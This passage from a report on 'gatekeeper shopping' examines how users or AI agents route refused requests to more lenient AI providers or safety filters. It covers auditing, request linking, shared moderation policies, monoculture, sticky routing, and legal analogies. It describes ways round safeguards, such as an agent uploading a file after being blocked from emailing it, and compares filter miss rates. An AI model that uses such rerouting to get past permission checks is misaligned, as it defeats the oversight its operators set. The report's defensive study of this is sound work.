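2. Count how many refusals led to a later approval of a linked request. For each one, record the time between them, whether the gatekeeper or the wording changed, and whether a person or the software made the second attempt.
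3. Have every gatekeeper judge a random sample of requests, and compare the results with what requesters obtained by choosing.
4. Have people grade a sample of the reversals, meaning the refusals that ended in an approval.

The count in the second step is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose provider 1 at Penmarrow refuses 300 requests in a month, staff take 120 of them to provider 2, and provider 2 approves 84. The auditor can resend all 120 to both providers in their original wording. If provider 1 now approves 18, chance accounts for about 18 of the 84 approvals. If provider 2 approves 60, the change of provider accounts for about 42 more. The remaining 24 came from rewording or added context, which could be an attempt to disguise the request or an honest clarification.

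With enough data, an auditor could also follow Lennox and estimate each refused request's chance of approval at the same gatekeeper and at another one. If people switch more often when the predicted gain from switching is larger, they are probably switching partly to find leniency.

The random sample in the third step distinguishes a lenient gatekeeper from one that receives easy requests. A gateway can assign a small share of live requests at random, or it can send copies to every gatekeeper, record the verdicts and discard the answers. When a request asks an agent to act, the copy should trigger only the permission check, not the action. Copying also discloses staff members' text to providers they didn't choose, so the company should use only providers whose contracts allow it.

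With 500 random requests for each provider, the margin of error on the difference between Penmarrow's two approval rates would be about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a true gap of 8 points. But if 2% of requests are harmful, a sample of 500 will contain only about ten harmful ones. The auditor should draw extra requests from the sensitive categories and from past refusals, and report those results separately.

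The auditor can then look for first choice, as Kronlund did. Penmarrow's staff sent provider 2 25% of their routine questions but 67% of their sensitive ones. Shopping would produce this pattern, but provider 2 may also just be better at biology. To help tell which, the auditor can examine a month in which one provider changed its rules but kept the same model. If staff moved their sensitive questions soon afterwards, the rules are the more likely reason. The auditor can also look at employees who have never had a refusal. If they favour provider 2 just as strongly for sensitive questions, quality is the more plausible explanation.

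For the fourth step, graders should see both versions of the request and the context, but not which gatekeeper refused or which decision came first. They decide whether the refusal was wrong, the approval was wrong, or the request had changed enough to justify both decisions. At least two people should grade each case, since even experts often disagree on borderline ones. The sample should also include refused requests that nobody retried and requests approved on the first try, so that graders can't assume every case is suspicious.

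If the graders found that 60 of Penmarrow's 84 reversals corrected a wrong refusal, 18 let through a harmful request and 6 were unclear, the second provider would have corrected about three mistakes for each one it made. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 18 could do. Either way, the company should fix the first provider's wrong refusals, because they give honest staff a reason to try another provider.

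### How linking goes wrong

All these counts depend on linking the right requests, and each way of linking makes its own errors.

| Linking by | What it misses | What it links wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One person with several accounts, or an agent and sub-agent with separate credentials | Different people who share an account or key, and one person's unrelated requests |
| Similarity of meaning | The same aim in a very different form, such as a question and then a program | Different people with the same ordinary question, and opposite aims in similar words |
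| Effect | Answers in text, and actions whose target the log doesn't record | Separate, legitimate jobs that change the same file or record |

Linking requests by account is easy to do and to explain, but a gateway often gives a whole application one key. All of the application's users then look like a single, very persistent requester. The auditor can avoid this if the application passes on an identifier for each user.

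To link requests by meaning, software usually converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats requests with similar numbers as related. The auditor has to choose how similar the numbers must be. A strict cut-off misses reworded requests, while a loose one might link a question about making a toxin with one about cleaning it up. Larger logs also produce more false links. Ten thousand requests form about 50 million pairs, so wrongly linking one pair in a million would still produce about 50 false links. Comparing each refusal only with later approvals greatly reduces the number of pairs.

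Linking requests by their effect works best for agents. If a permission system stops an agent from emailing a customer file and the agent then uploads the file to a website, the two commands share little wording, but both would send the file outside the company. To link them, the log must record what the refused action would have done, including the file and its destination. Many logs record only the tool's name and the refusal. A text answer usually has no observable effect until somebody uses it, if anybody ever does.

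An auditor should report results separately for pairs linked in one way and pairs linked in two or more. The second group will be smaller but more reliable. A time limit of one hour will catch an automatic fallback or an impatient employee, but not someone who comes back the following week.

### What one provider can see

The covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, described in OpenAI's 2026 threat report, shows all three kinds of link. The refused request and the later status report came from the same user (account), concerned the same campaign (meaning) and matched posts online (effect). The two requests were about two weeks apart, so a search limited to one day would have missed the connection.

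Even so, OpenAI could see only what happened on its own service and in public. It had no record of where the user went after the refusal, and it learned that the campaign had continued only because the user came back. If the user had taken the status report to another company as well, OpenAI's logs would have shown a single refusal and no further activity, the same record left by someone who gives up after a refusal.

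In OpenAI's 2025 report, the signs that malicious users work with several companies' models also came from what those users typed into ChatGPT. A user who kept each provider's work separate would leave no such trace. The other provider would be no better able to detect the switch, because a request that another company has refused looks like a new one.

Threat reports therefore establish that some malicious users combine models, and that at least one carried on after a refusal. They can't show how common this is, because they describe only cases that investigators found and chose to publish, with no count of all refused users for comparison. A company that runs its own gateway can measure this better because its logs cover every provider behind the gateway, though they don't cover employees' personal accounts.

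## Giving all gatekeepers the same rules

Gatekeeper shopping succeeds because gatekeepers disagree, so the most direct remedy is *harmonisation*, which means giving all gatekeepers the same rules, thresholds or decision procedure. Unlike a record of refusals, harmonisation also works against requesters who would have gone to a lenient gatekeeper first. How much it helps depends on what the gatekeepers share and how strict the common rules are.

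### Four depths of harmonisation

| What the gatekeepers share | Source of disagreement it removes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of harm | One gatekeeper checks for something that another ignores | What counts as harmful within a category |
| A written policy | Different definitions and exceptions | How each gatekeeper applies the text, and how strictly |
| Thresholds | Different overall strictness | Which requests each gatekeeper gets wrong |
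| One decision service | All differences between gatekeepers | The service's own verdicts from one run to the next |

The industry does not yet share a single list of harms. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that supervise AI models, found the existing lists unsuitable. Some had more than 50 categories, and some gave cyber attacks several entries while putting assault, drug offences and harassment into one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets, which often used different names for similar violations, into 15 categories. The industry group MLCommons has published a standard list that several leading laboratories refer to, but *SalamahBench* notes that many organisations still write their own. Some gatekeepers also can't switch lists easily. *Bielik Guard* (2026) explains that a classifier with fixed outputs can't read new categories in its prompt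 the way a guard built on a generative model can.

In the therapy study, Llama Guard flagged far more sessions than the other filters because it had a category for specialised advice. Giving all the filters the same categories would remove most of that gap, but they would still need a written policy to settle where hate speech begins.

Giving gatekeepers the same numerical threshold may not make them equally strict. Bluesky, a social network, automatically labels an image as self-harm if a commercial classifier scores it at 0.96 or more. The same cut-off could be much stricter or looser on another company's classifier. It is better to adjust each gatekeeper's cut-off until all of them miss the same share of requests in a common test set. Even then, they may miss different requests, so trying several gatekeepers can still get one through.

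With one decision service, every route calls the same check and obeys the result. A company can't rewrite its providers' policies, but it can put its own check in front of all of them. If the fictional Penmarrow Assays extended its company filter to hazardous protocols, the filter would refuse a question about them before the gateway or the employee's choice of provider mattered. The drawback is that every route then depends on one service. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Perspective has been deprecated, so the many platforms that adopted it now have to replace it.

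### A shared policy tested on Bluesky posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a shared written policy makes different models agree. The study used 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal sets: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements. Twelve general-purpose models then assigned each post one of ten harm labels or none.

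The full policy contained 177 rules in three parts: definitions of the labels, community guidelines that explain the principles, and detailed rules about what each label covers. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers assembled the detailed part from other documents.

The agreement scores here are Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but less distorted when most items get the same label. On the posts Bluesky had labelled, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reached 0.78 with the full policy, and they agreed more on the other sets. That score is high but not typical, because these two models generally agreed more than any other pair. In another test, where the models got the label definitions and ten typical posts for each label instead of the longer policy, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 reached 0.82. The two figures come from different pairs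 of models, so they don't show that examples produce more agreement than rules.

Some of the remaining disagreement wouldn't help a gatekeeper shopper. If one model labels an image sexual and another pornographic, AC1 counts a disagreement, but a gatekeeper that blocks both labels would refuse the image either way. The disagreements matter when one model finds no violation. For example, one post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat, citing the rule against inciting violence, while Qwen3.5 allowed it, citing the exception for vigorous debate.

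A longer policy might not settle such cases. When two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, they agreed only weakly on which model had decided better (a kappa of 0.27). State and federal bank examiners also gave different ratings under the same rulebook. But the type of text seems to matter. Detailed rules raised agreement between most pairs of models, while adding the general principles made little difference and sometimes lowered agreement slightly. Providers that adopt common principles but keep their own detailed rules should therefore expect little change in agreement.

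The shared policy brought the leading models' miss rates close together. The people judged 34.6% of the lookalike posts harmful. Of these, Gemma 4 missed 12%, Gemini 3.5 13%, GPT-5.6 14% and Qwen3.5 16%. A requester would gain little by picking one of these models over another. Trying all four could still help, because at least one would approve between 16% and 55% of the harmful posts, depending on how much their misses overlap.

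Models with safety training fitted in much less well. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's safety-tuned counterpart to the general model Llama 4 Scout, and Shieldstral is a safety model from Mistral. The table compares each with its general counterpart.

| Model | Policy it received | Harmful lookalike posts missed | Organisations' posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 53% | 15.34% |
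| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 48% | 4.46% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 7% | 1.97% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 4% | 7.25% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 5% | 1.55% |

Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy made it much less likely to flag harmless posts but hardly reduced its miss rate. It often passed targeted insults and non-sexual nudity that the policy required it to label and that Llama 4 Scout caught. If one approval were enough for a post to pass, adding Llama Guard to the four leading models would raise the smallest possible leak from 16% to 48%, even though all five had the same rules.

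Shieldstral erred in the other direction. It flagged 34% of the random posts, while people flagged 2.7%. Mistral designed it to accept different policies, so an inability to read new rules is a less likely explanation. The scoring method may have contributed, because the researchers asked it about ten types of harm separately and flagged a post if any score reached 0.5, which gave each post ten chances to be flagged. Both safety models are also smaller than their sibling models, so safety training may not explain the whole difference.

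A provider's own rules still apply under a shared policy. When the researchers supplied examples, Google's filter blocked 11.4% of the requests about posts that Bluesky had labelled, before Gemini could judge the posts, while GPT-5.6 answered every request. Even one company's gatekeepers can differ. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. An auditor therefore has to measure whether gatekeepers with a common policy behave alike.

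### How strict the common rules should be

If every gatekeeper copies the strictest one, wrong refusals increase. Among the five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested on explicit hate speech, Google's was the strictest and refused more than half of the harmless comments. If the other four copied its verdicts, no service would accept those comments.

If every gatekeeper copied the most lenient one, they would all miss what it misses. Microsoft's service was the most lenient here, missing more explicit hate than the others. Someone willing to try every service would gain nothing, since approval from Microsoft's was already enough. The extra harm would come from people who previously gave up after a stricter service rejected their comments.

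The common level doesn't have to be the strictest or the most lenient. Amazon's service kept both kinds of error below 10% on explicit hate, so adopting it everywhere would have been far better than a free choice among the five. But it missed more than half of implied hate. A company that uses one gatekeeper everywhere should choose it separately for each type of harm, then set the threshold according to how bad a miss and a wrong refusal would be.

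Equal rules also leave a refused AI system with a reason to ask again, because verdicts vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* tested 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, and one model gave inconsistent safety decisions on 32% of harmful prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipped even when the model always chose the most likely next word. Servers process requests in batches, and the mix of requests in a batch can slightly change the order of the calculations, which can change one word and then everything after it.

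These flips make little difference to a single request, but they help someone who keeps asking, even if every gatekeeper is the same service with the same settings.

### The objection that common rules bring common blind spots

If every gatekeeper is the same, they all make the same mistakes. Researchers call this concern *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can lead to worse decisions even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces.

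In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own ranking would have added new information, and its favourite among the remaining candidates could well have been better. They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm will use them whatever the other does, even though the two firms would make better hires on average if both ranked candidates themselves.

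The proof doesn't apply directly to AI gatekeepers, because it depends on a hired candidate being unavailable to the other firm. Approving a request doesn't use up anything that another gatekeeper needs. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and found no grave risk to overall welfare. But for AI gatekeepers too, asking the same algorithm twice provides no independent second opinion.

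A more serious problem is that every gatekeeper may refuse the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenisation* and measure it by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose two gatekeepers each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests. The share refused by both would be 0.25% if their errors were independent but 5% if their errors were identical, which gives a measure of 20.

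Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their overall error rates were almost the same. Providers that train their classifiers on the same safety data could therefore refuse the same legitimate requests even if their written rules differ. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. In one test with photographs, models built on a shared one failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch.

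Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the exclusion argument for hiring because, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. But they accept that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would get jobs when the algorithms differed. AI gatekeepers are like the threshold case because they can approve any number of requests. A biologist whom the common filter wrongly refuses is therefore worse off than one who can try another provider.

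Different companies' models already share many blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but a Google model and one from the company Writer still gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

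Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent judgement a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effective votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the thousand items tested. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

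*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judges that labelled shopping data and found that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a judge from a new family adds more than another from the same family. Neither task involved refusals, on which models probably agree less. Giving all gatekeepers the same rules would remove the differences that come from company policies but leave the errors that come from similar training.

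### Why the arrangement decides whether variety helps

Losing variety among gatekeepers makes a system less safe when all of them must approve a request, and safer when one approval is enough. The next table again uses two gatekeepers that each approve 10% of harmful requests and refuse 10% of legitimate ones, and adds the case where their errors are identical.

| Approvals needed | Gatekeepers' errors | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
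|---|---|---|---|
| One | Independent | 19% | 1% |
| One | Identical | 10% | 10% |
| Both | Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Both | Identical | 10% | 10% |

If both gatekeepers must approve a request, making them identical raises the share of harmful requests approved from 1% to 10%, so the monoculture objection is right about this arrangement. If one approval is enough, making them identical lowers that share from 19% to 10% but also raises wrong refusals from 1% to 10%, which is the exclusion problem again.

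In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, applying to more firms helped less when the firms shared a model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one when firms ranked applicants at random, but about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

A company can also keep several different filters without letting the requester choose among them. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one that everybody uses. In their hiring simulations, a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates picked the best candidates, separate rankings came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. A gateway could likewise run three classifiers on every request and combine their scores into one verdict that applies to all providers.

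If the gateway used the most favourable of the three classifiers' scores, it would approve whatever any classifier approved, as if the requester had tried all three. Averaging the scores avoids this, but correlated errors limit the benefit. In Kohli's main test, a majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The gateway also has to run every classifier on every request.

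If every gatekeeper uses the same filter, a trick that defeats it will work on every route. However, if one approval is enough, an attacker needs to defeat only the weakest gatekeeper even with different filters. A shared filter is also easier to repair, because one correction applies everywhere.

### The case for leaving the rules different

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether competition between rule-makers improves the rules. A company can incorporate in any state and follow that state's corporate law, and many of the largest have chosen Delaware. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that states competing for incorporation fees had weakened shareholders' protections to please the managers who choose the state, and he called for federal minimum standards.

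Roberta Romano disputed this in *Law as a Product* (1985). She reasoned that if Delaware's law harmed shareholders, a company's share price should fall when it moved there, but she found that prices tended to rise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies often move as part of a larger plan that could itself raise the price. But the mechanism is plausible, because investors can pay less for shares in a badly governed company, which gives managers a reason to choose better law.

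For AI gatekeepers, Romano's argument works better for wrong refusals than for harmful approvals. Customers notice when a provider refuses legitimate work and can switch providers, so competition pushes providers to correct those mistakes. People harmed by an answer are usually not the provider's customers, so they can't respond by paying it less. For harmful approvals, competition is more likely to produce the loosening that Cary feared.

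Another reason to keep rules different is that products have different needs. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a moderation model and test set for the gaming platform Roblox, argues that harm categories that don't fit a product cause filters to miss harmful content and wrongly refuse acceptable content. A children's game and a counselling service shouldn't have the same rules about sexual topics. *Policy Over Purpose* gives the example of reclaimed slurs, which are insulting in one setting and friendly in another. A shared rule that ignores this difference will silence some of the people it is meant to protect.

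Differences between gatekeepers also help people discover mistakes. If one provider refuses a routine protein-design question and another answers it, an auditor can see that one of them may be wrong. Identical gatekeepers would all refuse, and the logs would show no disagreement to investigate. Hedden and Raghavan found a similar effect in simulations where people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had performed better so far. When everyone shared the same information, the group more often failed to identify the better option than when separate groups learned independently.

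These arguments favour a version of Cary's remedy, in which every gatekeeper must refuse a short list of serious harms and can set its own rules for everything else. The list should cover harms that fall mainly on outsiders and that a single approval is enough to allow. For Penmarrow, the list would include dangerous laboratory protocols but not blunt language or medical advice. Employees could still look for a more lenient provider on ordinary subjects, where a second opinion does more good than harm. The company would have to test each provider on the listed harms, since Llama Guard's results show that a gatekeeper can be given the right policy and still miss nearly half of what it forbids.

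## Keeping each request with its first gatekeeper

Even with a short list of common rules, gatekeepers will still disagree about everything else. *Sticky routing* keeps a request, and its later versions, with the gatekeeper first assigned to it. It leaves the disagreements in place but tries to stop requesters from exploiting them. Courts, bank regulators and asylum authorities have all tried something similar, with mixed results.

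### How the tie works

1. Assign each request by a rule that the requester can't influence. A random draw qualifies if the requester can't repeat it. A rule based on the wording of the request doesn't, because the requester can change the wording.
2. Store the assignment with the request, in a record that neither the requester nor the calling application can edit.
3. Send every later version to the same gatekeeper. This depends on linking the versions by account, meaning or effect, with the errors that each kind of link brings.
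4. Decide in advance what ends the tie. A new fact might end it, or a decision by someone other than the requester. Withdrawing the request shouldn't.

The first and third steps do little without each other. In the earlier example of five independent gatekeepers, four miss 1% of harmful requests and one misses 30%. Here we also assume that harmful requesters know which one is lenient.

| Who picks the first gatekeeper | After a refusal | Harmful requests approved |
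|---|---|---|
| Requester | Can try the others | 33% |
| Requester | Stays with the first | 30% |
| Random draw | Can try the others | 33% |
| Random draw | Stays with the first | 7% |

Keeping a request with its first gatekeeper only helps if that gatekeeper is assigned at random, because requesters who could choose went to the lenient one first. Random assignment without this rule only changes the order in which a persistent requester visits all five.

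The 7% figure depends on a gatekeeper giving the same verdict each time. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, five attempts at the assigned gatekeeper would raise the figure to 21%. The system should therefore record both the assigned gatekeeper and its refusal, and ask for a new decision only when the request has changed in a way that matters.

The rule in the first step can assign requests by type instead of at random. At the fictional Penmarrow Assays, 36% of harmful protocol questions get an answer when employees can use both providers. An equal random draw with a tie would cut that to between 18% and 20%, depending on how many of provider 1's misses provider 2 shares. Sending every such question to provider 1 would cut it to 4%. Courts draw at random because they treat their judges as equals, but a company that has tested its gatekeepers knows they aren't equal and can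 assign each type of request to the one that handles it best. Random assignment is more useful where no gatekeeper is clearly better, or where the company wants to keep measuring them.

### Patent suits in Waco, Texas

American federal trial courts are organised into districts, many of which are split into divisions. Some divisions have a single judge, so a plaintiff who can choose the division can choose the judge. *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”* (Anderson and Gugliuzza, 2024) describes this as common across the country.

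The best-known case is Waco, in the Western District of Texas, where Alan Albright became the only judge in 2018. Albright, a former patent litigator, openly sought patent suits. According to The Texas Lawbook, plaintiffs filed 978 patent suits in the district in 2021, 95% of them in his court. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) reports that after three years on the bench he was receiving nearly a quarter of all new patent suits in the United States. Lawyers disagree about why plaintiffs chose his court. Gugliuzza told Bloomberg Law that Albright had a reputation for "forum selling", while a former clerk said the court attracted plaintiffs because it was fair, fast and efficient. Plaintiffs may well have wanted predictability as much as leniency.

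On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered Waco's patent suits to be randomly assigned among 12 judges. The law firm Goodwin (2023) compared the seven months from August 2022 with the same months a year earlier. Filings in Waco fell from 540 to 403, and Albright's share fell from 97% to 49%, though an even split among the 12 judges would have given him about 8%.

Much of the gap came from the court's practice of sending a new suit to the judge who already had a related one. Many plaintiffs had related suits before Albright because they had picked him earlier. In October 2022 a single company filed 18 suits, and all of them went to him for this reason. Goodwin notes that related suits don't explain all of Albright's share. Still, the episode shows that when a system ties new requests to gatekeepers that requesters have already chosen, the old choices persist under the new rule. A revised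 order in May 2024 was meant to close this gap, and by the first quarter of 2025 Albright had 2% of the country's patent cases, according to RPX's *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright’s Playbook*.

How much the order itself reduced filings is harder to determine. From August to March, the district's patent filings were down 31% from a year earlier, compared with 10% nationally, but Goodwin's figures also show a 35% fall in Delaware, which the Texas order didn't cover. The later figures are more persuasive. The law firm Robins Kaplan counted 882 new patent suits in the district in 2022 and 523 in 2023, and The Texas Lawbook gives 375 for 2024, when national filings rose by 22%.

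Many plaintiffs seem to have looked for another predictable judge. One week after the 2022 order, David Counts, the only judge in the district's Midland-Odessa division, adopted procedures based largely on Albright's. The order didn't apply to his division, and his patent caseload doubled in 2024, according to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright’s Caseload in 2024*. Other plaintiffs went to the neighbouring Eastern District. Those who filed in its Marshall division had a 90% chance of drawing Judge Rodney Gilstrap, compared with a one in 13 chance of drawing Albright in the Western District, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District*. Gilstrap oversaw 19% of new American patent litigation in 2025, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026).

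Random assignment therefore worked on the route it covered, but it also moved some of the demand to other routes. The same is likely to happen if an AI gateway assigns providers at random but developers keep direct keys to one of them.

### The 2024 guidance on assigning judges

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, tried to extend random assignment nationally. According to U.S. Courts, its policy calls for a draw among all the judges in a district for civil suits that seek to block or compel state or federal action. The policy does not cover patent suits between companies. The Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* offers several methods, including district-wide draws for all cases or for certain types, and sharing cases between a single-judge division and its neighbours.

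Courts don't have to comply. The chief judge of the Southern District of Texas welcomed the guidance for making clear that the policy was not a mandate, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. The judges of the Northern District of Texas met on 27 March 2024 and decided to change nothing, according to a letter from their chief judge to the Senate majority leader, reported by the Daily Journal. There appears to be no public list of the districts that followed the guidance, so its overall effect is unclear. Patent plaintiffs, at least, could still choose their judge in April 2026, when Bloomberg Law found three judges in other single-judge Texas divisions receiving more new suits than Albright.

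A voluntary rule is weak because the courts that attract cases under the existing system have the most reason to decline it. If even one of them declines, parties can still take their cases there.

### In re Vague

An Alabama case shows how a request can stay tied to its first gatekeeper after a random draw, and what it took to prove that anyone had tried to break that tie. In April 2022, two teams of lawyers filed separate suits in two federal districts against a state law restricting medical treatment for transgender minors. One suit was transferred to the other's district, where a random draw gave it to Judge Liles Burke. The judge with the other suit then passed it to Burke as well. Within two hours, both teams dismissed their suits, which the rules let them do without the court's permission.

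One team filed again four days later, in the other district and with entirely new plaintiffs. A random draw gave the suit to a different judge, who sent it to Burke the next day because Burke had already received two substantially similar cases. In May 2022 Burke granted much of the emergency relief the lawyers had wanted.

In proceedings called In re Vague, three judges took sworn testimony from all 39 lawyers involved. *Final Report of Inquiry* (Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, 2023) found that 11 of the lawyers had purposefully tried to get around random assignment. The lawyers who refiled said that the second transfer had looked irregular and that their new plaintiffs made the other district a natural choice. The panel didn't believe them, partly because four of the seven new plaintiffs lived in the district the lawyers had left. It accepted that lawyers may weigh up judges before a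 case is assigned, but objected to their "try[ing] to change the play" afterwards.

In *Boe v. Marshall* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025), Judge Burke reprimanded two lawyers for judge-shopping and removed them from the case. He reprimanded and fined a third for misleading the panel, and did not sanction the other eight. The three sanctioned lawyers argued on appeal that the process was so extraordinary "as to approach unprecedented", according to Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*.

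For a system designer, the difference in effort matters more than the reprimands. Sending the new suit back to Burke took one day and required no finding about anyone's motives, while establishing those motives took nearly three years. The link between the cases held because the court based it on the substance of the dispute. If the court had linked cases only by plaintiff, the new names would have broken the link.

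The related-case practice in Waco was much like Alabama's, but it had the opposite effect because it returned cases to a judge the plaintiffs had picked rather than one assigned at random.

### Banks under orders from their regulator

American banks can choose between state and national charters, but Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, generally stops a bank from switching between the two while it is under a formal enforcement order or a less formal agreement about a significant supervisory matter. A bank is therefore tied to its regulator only after an adverse finding, and it can still pick the regulator it prefers when it opens or while it is in good standing.

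The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and CSBS's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) explains how a bank can get permission to switch regulators. The new regulator must send the old one a plan for dealing with the bank's problems, and the old one has 30 days to block the switch by objecting. A bank that switches keeps its existing ratings and its outstanding programme of corrections. A bank can still legally switch just before an order is issued, but the old regulator must tell the new one about any proceedings likely to end in an order and give it access to its files on them.

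Regulators expected exceptions to be rare. A recent one involved United Texas Bank, which had been under an order since August 2024 over its controls against money laundering. The bank applied to move to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The OCC approved the move in *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026) after both existing regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking, said they didn't object. The bank had to accept a new order with "substantively similar" requirements.

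Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr disagreed, writing in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that the bank hadn't made a compelling case for an exception. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the new order seemed to have dropped the old one's separate requirements on corporate governance. It is too early to say whether the bank is now less well supervised. But a veto offers no protection if the first gatekeeper won't use it, and conditions can weaken when a second gatekeeper rewrites them.

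The letter says regulators have approved only a few exceptions since 2010. This is consistent with the law strongly deterring switches, but it doesn't show how many troubled banks would have switched without it.

### The Dublin rule on asylum claims

The European Union's Dublin rule assigned each asylum claim to one state, but the assignment often failed. Officials chose the state by working down a list of criteria, starting with close family, then visas and the place of first entry. For many people, the responsible state was the first EU country they had reached. If they travelled on and applied elsewhere, the second country was supposed to send them back.

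In 2023 Germany asked other states to take responsibility for roughly 75,000 people. They agreed in about three quarters of cases, but only about 5,000 people were transferred. Some of those transfers came from earlier years' requests, so the figures don't give an exact success rate, but the gap is far too large for timing to explain.

One cause was a deadline. If a transfer didn't happen within six months, or 18 if the person had absconded, responsibility passed to the country where the person was. Anyone who could avoid removal past the deadline therefore got the second gatekeeper. Another cause was that the assigned state sometimes couldn't or wouldn't meet its obligations. European courts stopped transfers to Greece in 2011 because of conditions there, and Italy stopped accepting most transfers at the end of 2022. States at the external border had little reason to help, since the rule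 gave them a large share of the work.

The Asylum and Migration Management Regulation replaced Dublin in mid-2026. It keeps the basic tie between an applicant and the responsible state but makes it last longer. A state of first irregular entry generally stays responsible for 20 months rather than 12, and the transfer deadline for someone who absconds can be extended to three years. A state that wants to return an applicant now sends a notification instead of a request, and other states must help those under the most pressure. The regulation has applied for only a few months, which is too short a time to judge its results.

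People seeking asylum often move on to join relatives or because they speak the language, so they are a poor model of someone with a harmful request. The administrative lesson carries over better, which is that assigning responsibility achieved little when carrying out the assignment was expensive and a missed deadline cancelled it. Software can enforce an assignment more easily, because a gateway can be set not to send the request anywhere else.

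### What to tie in an AI system

A request can be tied to its first gatekeeper by session, account, task or intended effect. A session tie is the easiest to build but the weakest, because opening a new chat ends it. It can also keep the user with the second gatekeeper instead of the first. When one model refuses and another takes over, Anthropic's service can send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model.

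Tying the gatekeeper to a person's account lasts longer, but a single draw then determines how the system treats all of their requests. Drawing separately for each type of sensitive request is better, because an employee who gets a strict gatekeeper for biology doesn't automatically get the strictest one for everything else. Tying the gatekeeper to a task, through a change ticket for example, suits work that already has an identifier, as long as the requester can't simply open another ticket.

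For agents, it is best to tie requests to their first gatekeeper by intended effect. If a permission check stops an agent from sending customer records outside the company, the same check should handle any later attempt to send them, whichever tool is used, including attempts by sub-agents the agent creates. The Alabama court did the equivalent when it considered which law the new plaintiffs were challenging rather than who they were. For text answers, a company will usually have to match requests by account and subject.

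### New accounts

If each account is assigned its own gatekeeper, a person can get a new random draw by opening another account. With five gatekeepers, one of them lenient, someone with three accounts has a 49% chance of drawing the lenient one at least once, and someone with ten accounts has an 89% chance. The assignment should therefore be tied to something hard to duplicate, such as the staff login inside a company, or a verified organisation or payment method for a public service. An employee could still ask a colleague to submit the question, and the system would catch this only if it linked requests by their meaning or effect.

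### When the gatekeeper is unavailable or changes

The assigned gatekeeper will sometimes be down. Holding every request until it recovers is safe but may delay ordinary work intolerably. A reasonable compromise is to name a backup when the request is assigned, choosing one that is at least as strict on the request's subject. The backup should handle only requests that the first gatekeeper hasn't decided, so that refused requests stay refused during an outage.

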